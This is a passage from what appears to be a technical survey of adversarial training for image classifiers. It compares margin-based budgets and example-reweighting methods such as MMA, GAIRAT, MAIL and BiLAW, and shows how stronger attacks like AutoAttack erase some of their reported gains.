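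4. It stores the distance to this point as the image's new margin. If the distance is below d_max, the altered image joins the training batch.
5. It updates the weights with cross-entropy. Altered images have a weight of 2/3, clean versions of correctly classified images 1/3, and misclassified images 1.

The line search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Suppose PGD succeeds with a budget of 8/255 and the boundary on that line is at 5.3/255. The search tests 4/255 (classified correctly), 6/255 (misclassified), 5/255 (correct) and 5.5/255 (misclassified), and after ten halvings it has located the boundary to within 0.01/255. PGD may not have found the shortest direction to the boundary, though, so the estimated distance can be too large.

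Every altered image has a true-class probability of about 0.5, so each pushes its true logit upward with the same strength, about 0.5. In the standard-training example, the strength ranged from 0.15 for image A to 0.85 for image C. MMA varies the size of the alteration rather than the strength of the push.

Ding and colleagues added the clean term because the loss was otherwise so flat around each image that δ* was hard to find with PGD. With a cap of 32/255, the term raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.3% to 47.2% but, surprisingly, lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4%. Their explanation is that a steeper loss makes the training attacks stronger, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness.

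### What a fixed budget does instead

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose each input is a single number, there are two classes, and the attacker can move the input in only one direction. All distances are in units of 1/255. Input P has a logit margin of 0.2, and input Q has a logit margin of 1.2. Both margins fall by 0.1 per unit the input moves, so the input-space margins are 2 for P and 12 for Q.

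| | P (margin 2) | Q (margin 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget: size of alteration | 8 | 8 |
| Logit margin there | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cross-entropy there | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| MMA: size of alteration | 2 | 12 |
| Logit margin there | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy there | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the fixed budget, the model must learn to classify P correctly six units beyond the current boundary, but for Q it only has to become more confident at a point it already classifies correctly. With MMA, it has to move both boundaries outward, provided the cap is above 12. With a cap of 10, Q's altered version would drop out of training.

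Suppose that a training step with the fixed budget improves P's logit margin at a distance of 8 from −0.6 to −0.5. If the whole line shifts up by 0.1, the boundary moves out from 2 to 3. But the line could also become flatter, with a margin of 0 at a distance of 1 and −0.5 at a distance of 8. The boundary then moves in from 2 to 1, even though the training loss improves by the same amount.

The distance at which the logit margin reaches −0.6 grows in both cases, from 8 to 9 in one and from 8 to 9.4 in the other. This distance is an upper bound on P's input-space margin, so increasing it does not necessarily increase the margin.

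Suppose the step raises Q's logit margin at distance 8 from 0.4 to 0.5. The distance at which the logit margin falls to 0.4 is now greater than 8. This distance is a lower bound on Q's margin, because the boundary is even further out. Q's margin could therefore shrink from 12, but it must stay above 8.

Ding and colleagues prove that any update that lowers the worst logit-margin loss within ε raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, an upper bound when ε is larger, and the margin itself when the two are equal. With cross-entropy, the lower-bound result holds approximately. Most margins are close to zero early in training, so a fixed ε of 8/255 starts out too large for most images. This is also an argument for using a single ε for all images and raising it gradually.

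To test the theory, they tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measuring each alteration by its Euclidean length rather than its largest entry. By the end of training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA with a cap of 3.0. Fixed-budget training also pushed some margins beyond 2.5. These results fit the theory, but they come from the largest fixed budget tried in this setting, where the theory predicts the most trouble.

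### MMA's original results

The main experiments used WideResNet-28-4, a smaller network than WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10. Each model was tested with 320 100-step PGD attacks per image at every budget. Ten were generated against the model itself, and the rest against the other 31 models in the study. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The average covers clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

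| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 27.3 |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| Standard, ε = 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 28.9 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 29.4 |
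| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 30.5 |

At the usual perturbation budget, MMA's robust accuracy was at most 0.7 points higher than that of standard training. The gap was wider for larger perturbations. At 16/255, MMA reached 18.9% robust accuracy, compared with 12.3% for standard training, with similar clean accuracy.

MMA was also much less sensitive to its main setting than standard training was. Raising MMA's cap from 12/255 to 32/255 reduced clean accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas doubling standard training's fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced it by 16.3 points. With a fixed budget of 24/255, standard training's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. MMA can tolerate a cap that is too high because an image's alteration grows only as its margin does.

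TRADES was 5.7 points more robust than the best MMA model at 8/255, although it used a larger network. MMA was more robust only at 16/255 and above. TRADES's lead at 8/255 may be partly because MMA leaves misclassified images unaltered, which sharply reduced robustness in MART's 13% experiment.

### Adjusting each budget after an attack

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) aimed to recover clean accuracy rather than increase robustness. They argue that a budget of 8/255 is impossible to satisfy for some images. For example, a perturbation of this size can make one CIFAR-10 bird look like a deer. A network that still classifies the altered image as a bird will misclassify real deer that look similar.

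Their method stores a budget ε_i for each image and adjusts it once per epoch by a small amount γ:

- If the network withstands PGD with a budget of ε_i + γ, the proposed new budget is ε_i + γ.
- If it fails that test but withstands PGD at ε_i, the proposal is to keep ε_i.
- If it fails both, the proposal is ε_i − γ.

The new budget is a weighted average of the old one and the proposed one, which prevents sudden changes. With equal weights and γ = 2/255, an image with a budget of 6/255 that withstands an attack at 8/255 gets a new budget of 7/255. Unlike MMA, the method needs no line search, but a budget can take many epochs to approach the image's margin. Training starts with about ten epochs at a common budget, because a network with random weights fails almost every attack, which would shrink all the budgets. As in MMA, misclassified images are not perturbed.

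The comparison below uses PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed → adaptive | PGD, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 → 87.3 | 42.4 → 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.9 → 91.3 | 44.8 → 46.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 → 63.9 | 19.9 → 17.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.6 → 68.8 | 25.5 → 24.4 |

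Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points, and robust accuracy fell by one to three points in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose under direct attacks but fell from 62.8% to 58.2% under attacks prepared on another network. The paper also gives a clean accuracy of 90.7% for this network.

Using a smaller ε for every example would also improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness, so Balaji and colleagues compared their adaptive models with models trained at every fixed ε from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive models achieved a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of the fixed-ε models. The initial epochs also affect this balance. Without them, ResNet-18 reached 89.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 38.1% under attack.

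The drawback was greater on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, where the baseline used a fixed budget of 16/255. With a 50-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7%. Under attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong class, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.6% at 8/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255.

### Setting budgets from the probability margin

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, replace the search with a formula:

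ε_i = exp(a · m_i) · 8/255

Here m_i is the probability margin of the clean image and a is a constant, set to 0.58 for standard training on CIFAR-10. Sample image A would get a budget of 13.6/255, B would get 9.5/255 and C would get 6.7/255. Secure images get larger budgets on the reasoning that an attack of fixed size raises their loss less than it raises the loss of fragile images, so they need a larger alteration to be useful in training.

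The formula avoids the extra computation of a search, but doubling B's logits would raise B's budget from 9.5/255 to 11.3/255 without moving the decision boundary. A second version of the rule replaces m_i with the root-mean-square difference between the true class's probability and every class's probability. This difference is never negative, so even misclassified images get a budget of at least 8/255.

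The following results are for the first version, on WideResNet-34-10 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Base method | Clean, before → after | PGD-20, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.2 → 86.8 | 56.1 → 59.2 | 51.9 → 54.2 |
| TRADES | 84.7 → 86.1 | 56.3 → 59.1 | 53.1 → 54.4 |
| MART | 84.2 → 85.7 | 58.1 → 60.7 | 51.1 → 53.8 |

Both kinds of accuracy improved, although the gains under AutoAttack were smaller for standard training and TRADES. With ResNet-18, standard training gained 2.0 points under AutoAttack and lost 0.3 on clean images. With WideResNet-34-10, MMA scored 44.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for standard training.

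The formula may not account for all of the improvement. Fakorede and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of just 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and applied the formula only afterwards, while the baselines kept the settings from their original papers. Fakorede and colleagues say the early phase helped protect clean accuracy.

### Setting budgets by class

When some classes have far more training images than others, a network tends to favour the common ones. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counters this with RobustLT, which gives rarer classes larger perturbation budgets. Altering a rare class's images more pushes the decision boundary away from them and towards the common classes.

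Let K_y be the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in class y. The budget for class y is

ε_y = (1 − b) · ε + b · ε · √(ln K_y) / (average of √(ln K) over all training images)

The constant b, between 0 and 1, controls how much the budgets differ. Their average over the training images stays at ε. The square root comes from an analysis of a two-class linear classifier, where balancing the classes requires a difference in budget roughly proportional to √(ln K).

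In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, and b was 0.3. With ε = 8/255, the formula gives the largest class a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest a budget of 12.9/255. RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero over the first 80% of training.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues added it to several existing methods, including AT-BSL, which combines adversarial training with a correction of the logits for class frequency. The rare-class column below averages over the eight smallest of the ten classes, and both robust columns use 20-step PGD at 8/255.

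| AT-BSL network | Clean, before → after | Robust, all classes | Robust, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 77.1 → 77.6 | 38.0 → 42.1 | 28.6 → 36.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 72.9 → 73.4 | 38.4 → 38.9 | 31.5 → 32.5 |

On the wide network, accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 34.6% to 37.5%. For standard adversarial training on that network, clean accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 27.5%. But when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, AT-BSL gained 4.3 points under PGD and lost 1.5 points on clean images.

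Example-specific methods give fragile images smaller alterations, whereas RobustLT often does the opposite and gives larger ones to the rare classes, where the network is least robust. The example-specific methods reduce the budget for an ambiguous image to avoid requiring robustness that the network can't achieve. RobustLT increases the budget for a rare class to offset its small share of the training data.

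## How do losses give borderline examples more weight?

Reweighting changes how much each altered image counts in training, whereas adaptive budgets change how far the attacker may move each image. With reweighting, the attacker gets the full budget of 8/255 for every image, and the trainer multiplies the altered image's loss by a weight. The weight is large for images near or beyond the decision boundary and small for images well on the correct side.

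### The capacity argument

The usual justification for reweighting is that networks have limited capacity. Adversarial training requires the right answer throughout a box of alterations around each image, whereas ordinary training requires it only for the image itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that even very large networks can't fit all these boxes, so training should use the network's capacity for the most vulnerable images. In their experiments, every method was more robust on a wide network than on ResNet-18. This fits the premise that capacity is limited, but it doesn't show that secure images use it up.

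The reweighted objective is

min over θ of Σ_i ω_i · L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i), with every ω_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i ω_i = 1

Standard adversarial training is the special case in which all weights are equal. Because the total is fixed, giving one image more weight means giving the others less. In practice, the trainer rescales the weights within each batch so that they average 1, which keeps the loss on its usual scale. The weights don't affect the search for δ_i, because multiplying an image's loss by a positive constant doesn't change which perturbation makes it largest.

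### GAIRAT and MAIL

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) measures closeness to the boundary by counting attack steps. Let K be the total number of PGD steps and κ the number needed to make the network misclassify the image. An image that the network already gets wrong has κ = 0, and one that withstands the whole attack has κ = K. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, give the weight as

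ω = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Raising λ moves all the weights closer to 1, which brings the method closer to standard training.

Margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses the probability margin, PM, instead:

ω = sigmoid( −γ(PM − β) ), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

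The constant β is the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how steeply the weight falls around that point. MAIL normally computes the margin on the altered image. Computing it on the clean image gave slightly lower robust accuracy.

The weighting formulas in GAIRAT and MAIL have the same shape, because (1 + tanh t)/2 equals sigmoid(2t). The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they measure an example's closeness to the decision boundary.

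Wang, Liu and colleagues preferred a continuous measure for two reasons. First, with ten PGD steps, κ can take only eleven values, so the weight changes abruptly from one value to the next. At λ = 0, it is 0.88 for κ = 4, 0.50 for κ = 5 and 0.12 for κ = 6. Second, κ = 10 groups images far from the boundary with images that one more step would have pushed across it.

The step count also depends on the route the attack takes. In one of their examples, PGD stalled after about 14 steps and failed to fool the network within 50, so the image's κ marked it as highly secure. But a version of PGD with momentum and better step sizes fooled the network at step 15.

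The probability margin depends only on the network's output at the altered image, not on how the attack reached that image. But PGD still chooses the image, so if the attack stalls, the margin will be too large and the weight too small, just as with κ. The weight also changes when the logits are rescaled, as do budgets based on the probability margin. With γ = 5 and β = 0, doubling the logits of the altered image B would raise its MAIL weight from 0.62 to 0.74.

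### Weights for the three sample images

For GAIRAT, suppose image A withstands all ten steps and B fails at the fourth. C is already misclassified, so its κ is 0. The table uses λ = 0 for GAIRAT, and γ = 5 and β = 0 for MAIL. The last three rows show each image's share of the total upward push on the true logits. An image's push is its weight times 1 − p_y, the size of the cross-entropy gradient.

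| | A, secure | B, borderline | C, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed, κ | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| GAIRAT weight | 0.00005 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Probability margin, altered image | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| MAIL weight | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Share of push, standard training | 9% | 38% | 53% |
| Share of push, GAIRAT | under 0.001% | 38% | 62% |
| Share of push, MAIL | 0.3% | 31% | 68% |

Reweighting cuts A's share of the update to 0.3% with MAIL and to practically nothing with GAIRAT. The trainer recomputes the weights for every batch, so A will regain weight if it drifts towards the boundary, but until then the loss does almost nothing to prevent that drift.

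Most of A's share goes to C, the misclassified image, and none goes to the borderline one. Both formulas give the largest weights to images on the wrong side of the boundary. MAIL does this deliberately because it treats misclassified images as the most critical. MART also emphasises such images, but its soft weight applies only to the KL term, so a secure image keeps its full cross-entropy loss.

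Wang, Liu and colleagues used more extreme settings with cross-entropy than those in the table. With γ = 10 and β = −0.5, the weights are 0.000004 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.73 for C. B, which the attack only just moves across the boundary, then contributes almost nothing, and C supplies 98% of the push. When they combined MAIL with TRADES, they used γ = 2 and β = 0, which gives much milder weights of 0.18, 0.55 and 0.77. In that version the weight multiplies only the KL term, and every image keeps its full clean cross-entropy.

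A related method, weighted margin-aware minimax risk (WMMR), weights each example by exp(−α · PM), which keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. With α = 5, C would get about 12 times as much weight as B. In the table's version of MAIL, C gets only 1.5 times as much because the sigmoid levels off.

### The unweighted phase and the original results

Early in training, the network's predictions are poor, so its margins are an unreliable measure of which images are hard. Weights based on them could make training worse and reinforce the errors in the weights. MAIL therefore keeps every weight at 1 for the first 74 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate, following GAIRAT's schedule. Reweighting then begins at about the point where robust overfitting usually starts.

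Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-100 | WideResNet-32-10, clean | WideResNet-32-10, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 49.4 |
| GAIRAT | 83.2 | 54.8 | 86.3 | 58.7 |
| MAIL | 84.5 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 58.9 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 52.7 | 86.4 | 54.9 |
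| MAIL with TRADES | 81.8 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 57.4 |

With cross-entropy, MAIL raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points on the small network and 9.4 on the large one. GAIRAT did almost as well, so the continuous measure made little difference under this attack. The gains over TRADES were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.5 points, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

The baseline was weak here too. Pang and colleagues' standard training reached 53.6% with ResNet-18, though under an easier ten-step attack. The choice of attack matters even more for these methods, since neither GAIRAT nor MAIL with cross-entropy beat standard training under AutoAttack.

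### Weighting by entropy

Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT) weights each example by the network's uncertainty instead of a margin. The weight is proportional to the entropy of the prediction on the altered image, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

The entropies of the altered images are 0.52 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.73 for C. EWAT therefore gives the most weight to the borderline image, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL give the most to the misclassified one. EWAT's weights are also much closer together. A's weight is more than half of B's, so secure images still contribute. The calculation does not use the true label, so a confidently wrong prediction gets as little weight as an equally confident right one.

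### Learning the weights

All these formulas fix in advance how the weight depends on the network's output. Holtz and colleagues instead train a second, small network to choose the weights, a method they call BiLAW (bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting).

The small network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is a list of margins, one for each class. Each margin is the true class's probability minus that class's probability. For the clean image B, the list is (0, 0.30, 0.50). A single margin uses only the strongest wrong class, but Holtz and colleagues found that attacks often push an image into a different wrong class, especially when the network is robust.

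To train the small network, they set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set. Each update has three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on attacked validation images, and adjust the small network to reduce that loss.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial, and update it with the new weights.

The second step raises an image's weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average validation gradient, because such an image helps with images outside the training set. The weight falls if the gradients point in opposite directions. Vulnerable images generally got large weights, although the procedure doesn't require this. Birds, cats and other animals got large weights more often, while ships and cars tended to get small ones. Many of the heavily weighted images showed unusual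 poses or cluttered backgrounds.

The results below are for WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

Unlike MAIL, BiLAW improved both clean accuracy and robustness. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose by four points. The 1.5-point gain under AutoAttack is less certain, because each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On a small six-layer network, BiLAW beat standard training by 9.8 points under PGD but only 2.4 under AutoAttack.

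Holtz and colleagues also tried setting each weight directly from the agreement between gradients, without the small network. This version reached 52.8% accuracy under PGD but only 42.9% under AutoAttack, five points below standard training. The small network seems to help because it computes each weight from the margins, so images with similar margins get similar weights.

### Attacking only some of the examples

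A weight close to zero wastes computation, since the trainer runs a full PGD attack on an image and then almost ignores the result. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, use the margin to decide which images to attack in the first place. They draw a quarter of each batch at random, with probabilities proportional to

1 / ( |logit margin| + a small constant )

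The selected images go through ten-step PGD. The loss is their average cross-entropy after the attack plus a multiple of the average clean cross-entropy for the whole batch. Selection is uniform for the first two epochs, for the same reason that MAIL begins with equal weights.

The clean logit margins of A, B and C are 3.46, 0.69 and −0.69. If the method drew one of the three, A would have a 9% chance of being chosen, and B and C 45% each. B and C are equally likely because the formula uses the margin's absolute value. For the same reason, an image that the network misclassifies by a wide margin is as unlikely to be drawn as one it classifies correctly by an equally wide margin. This differs from MAIL, which gives such errors the largest weights, but it agrees with the finding in MART's 13% experiment that misclassified images don't need a strong attack.

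On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues found:

| Images attacked | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 11.6 |
| A quarter, chosen at random | 71.3 | 30.2 |
| A quarter, chosen by margin | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| All | 78.7 | 38.0 |

Choosing images by margin beat choosing them at random by ten points and even did slightly better than attacking every image. However, the version that attacked every image was far less robust than Pang and colleagues' baseline, so these results don't show that selection can match well-tuned adversarial training. Oddly, attacking a random quarter of the images reduced clean accuracy more than attacking all of them.

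Attacking a quarter of the images cuts the attack's computation by three quarters, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction.

### A loss written by GPT-5.4

Language models have also begun to design losses of this kind. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models could invent machine-learning methods. One of its 140 tasks was to write an adversarial training procedure for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The models could read the code of the baselines, which included standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and could test their own methods up to three times.

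OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only model to use the logit margin explicitly. In its method, the attack raises the sum of cross-entropy and ln(1 + exp(−m′)), where m′ is the altered image's logit margin. The second part grows as a wrong class overtakes the true one. The training loss is

clean cross-entropy + 1.2 · w · (cross-entropy against a softened label) + 0.6 · w · ln(1 + exp(−m′))

The softened label mixes the true label with the network's clean prediction. The weight w depends on the clean image, with m as its logit margin:

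w = 0.35 + 0.65 · max( 1 − p_y, sigmoid(−m) )

This gives 0.38 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.81 for C. The constant 0.35 keeps the weight of a secure image from falling almost to zero, as it does in GAIRAT.

The margin term in this weight has no effect. If p_j is the probability of the leading wrong class, sigmoid(−m) equals p_j / (p_y + p_j), or 1 − p_y / (p_y + p_j). The sum p_y + p_j is at most 1, so dividing p_y by it can't make p_y smaller. Therefore sigmoid(−m) is never larger than 1 − p_y, and the maximum of the two is always 1 − p_y. For B, sigmoid(−m) is 0.33 and 1 − p_y is 0.40. GPT-5.4's weight is therefore MART's soft weight, scaled down and with a constant added. The logit margin influences training only through the attack and the last term of the loss.

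The benchmark scales each measurement so that the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4 over the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which include this one. That was the highest average among the five models, but below the 45.6 of the best human-designed baselines. The average is only weak evidence about this loss because it also covers seven other tasks.

Of the five models' methods, Qwen 3.6 Plus's performed best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worst on MNIST. Its loss has no explicit margin. It adds a cross-entropy term and a KL term for the altered image to the clean cross-entropy, and weights both added terms by 1 − p_y(x′).

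### Giving hard examples less weight

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, reduce an image's weight as its loss rises, which is the reverse of the usual approach. They want a network to withstand as many random alterations as possible, rather than the single worst one, and they argue that extreme examples distract from this aim.

Within a batch, each weight is proportional to exp(−c · loss), where c is a positive constant. For cross-entropy, this exponential equals the true class's probability on the altered image raised to the power c. With c = 1, A, B and C would get 61%, 29% and 11% of the total weight. With c = 10, A would get more than 99.9%.

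With a large c, training concentrates on the easiest images and the model learns almost nothing from the hard ones, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call "catastrophic weight collapse". Their theory contains a second factor that would prevent the collapse, because it is large for images with many harmful alterations nearby and so offsets the small exponential. But computing this factor for every image is impractical, so the algorithm leaves it out and sets c to 0.001 instead.

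This prevents the collapse by making the weights almost equal. C's weight is then only 0.2% below A's, and even a loss of 10 would lower an image's weight by only 1%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 32.5% with the weights and 32.2% without them. The share of random alterations withstood at the largest scale tested fell from 80.6% to 79.8%. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, that share was 3.1 points lower without the weights. Weights this close to equal are unlikely to have caused that difference, and variation between runs seems a better explanation.

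The method's other change has a much larger effect. It replaces PGD with a noisy search that samples harmful alterations instead of looking for the worst one. On ResNet-18, the full method withstood 80.6% of random alterations, against 77.0% for standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 13 points lower.

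## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the gains reported for MART, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL were measured with PGD, and a single attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Kanai and colleagues retrained these methods and EWAT under similar conditions and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL had robust accuracy eight to eleven points lower than standard adversarial training.

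### The re-evaluation

Kanai and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. They also trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255 throughout, and each figure is an average over three runs. They used the loss functions in the original code for MART, GAIRAT and MAIL. They trained MMA on its own schedule because its algorithm is so different.

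The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the small network. PGD and C&W ran for 100 steps. C&W optimizes the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, and SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| MART | 78.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| MMA | 85.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
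| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 79.5 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| EWAT | 82.8 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.2 |

Under PGD, GAIRAT was 9.5 points ahead of standard training, MAIL 2.5 and MART 1.5. Under AutoAttack all three were behind, GAIRAT by 10.3 points, MAIL by 8.4 and MART by 1.1. EWAT matched standard training under both attacks. TRADES, which doesn't single out any examples, reached 48.8% under AutoAttack, more than any method in the table.

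MMA had the highest clean accuracy on every dataset. It beat standard training by 3.9 points here and by 7.6 points on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it lost more robustness than it gained in clean accuracy.

AutoAttack gave a similar picture elsewhere:

| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| MART | 50.4 | 46.9 | 23.9 |
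| MMA | 43.1 | 41.0 | 18.4 |
| GAIRAT | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| MAIL | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| EWAT | 51.6 | 47.6 | 23.5 |

On SVHN, MART beat standard training by 1.3 points and EWAT beat it by 2.0 points. On CIFAR-100, MART led standard training by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, and its clean accuracy was 3.8 points lower. Kanai and colleagues suggest that MART does better than the pure weighting methods because it changes more than the weights.

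They then attacked the same networks with larger budgets. In the original MMA experiments, MMA beat standard training under PGD at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the small network on CIFAR-10 scored lower with MMA (8.8%) than with standard training (13.6%), but MMA still led on SVHN, with 14% against 10.6%. MART's small lead over standard training on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 grew at 16/255, where it scored 9.4% against 7.5%.

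The comparison has some weaknesses. Kanai and colleagues were also testing their own replacement loss, and they tuned its settings but took those of GAIRAT and MAIL from published code. They also selected the version of each network to keep by its accuracy under PGD, which is a poor guide if PGD overstates a method's robustness.

Still, other groups found the same problem with GAIRAT. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed MAIL, tested ResNet-18 under AutoAttack and measured 33.4% accuracy with GAIRAT and 44.9% with standard adversarial training. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, which introduced GAIRAT, also acknowledges that the method does not defend equally well against all attacks.

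The evidence on MART is less consistent. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 48.4% for MART, 3.5 points above their standard training baseline of 44.9%. But Kanai and colleagues' baseline was about three points higher, and MART's lead disappears against it.

### Why PGD can overstate robustness

PGD usually raises cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k · (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

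Each term points in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and one wrong class, and is weighted by the probability p_k. The attack follows the sum of these directions, although it needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one.

This is a poor strategy when the logits are close together. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight 0. Softmax gives the rival a probability of 0.17 and the other eight a total of 0.62. The rival's term then has only 22% of the weight in the sum, and the rest goes to classes with little chance of winning. If the attacker multiplies all the logits by 10 before applying softmax, the rival's share rises to 99.7%. The attack then concentrates on the rival, and the classifier's decisions stay the same.

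In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked GAIRAT by multiplying the logits by a constant α while generating the altered images, then testing those images on the unmodified network. The network was WideResNet-32-10, and the budget was 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Training | 20-step PGD, α = 1 | 20-step PGD, α = 10 |
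|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| GAIRAT | 53.8 | 43.9 |

GAIRAT's seven-point lead depended on the scale of the logits. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by values of α from 0.01 to 100 and found that the attack was strongest against GAIRAT at 10 and against standard training at 1. Under the strongest attack on each method, GAIRAT was about three points less robust than standard training. Without rescaling, even 200 small steps of PGD barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

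Rescaling weakens the attack on the network from standard training because that network already has wide logit margins on many images. The clean version of image A, for example, has a logit margin of 3.46. Multiplying it by 10 reduces 1 − p_y to about 10⁻¹⁵. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, such a p_y rounds to 1, so the gradient becomes tiny and inaccurate. This is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein described. Cross-entropy can therefore weaken an attack when logit margins are very large as well as when they are very small.

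Attacking the margin itself, as C&W does, avoids the need to choose a scale. AutoAttack includes a loss that also divides by a second logit difference:

−( z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the clean image B, the fraction is −0.69 / 1.79 = −0.39. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −6.9 / 17.9, which has the same value.

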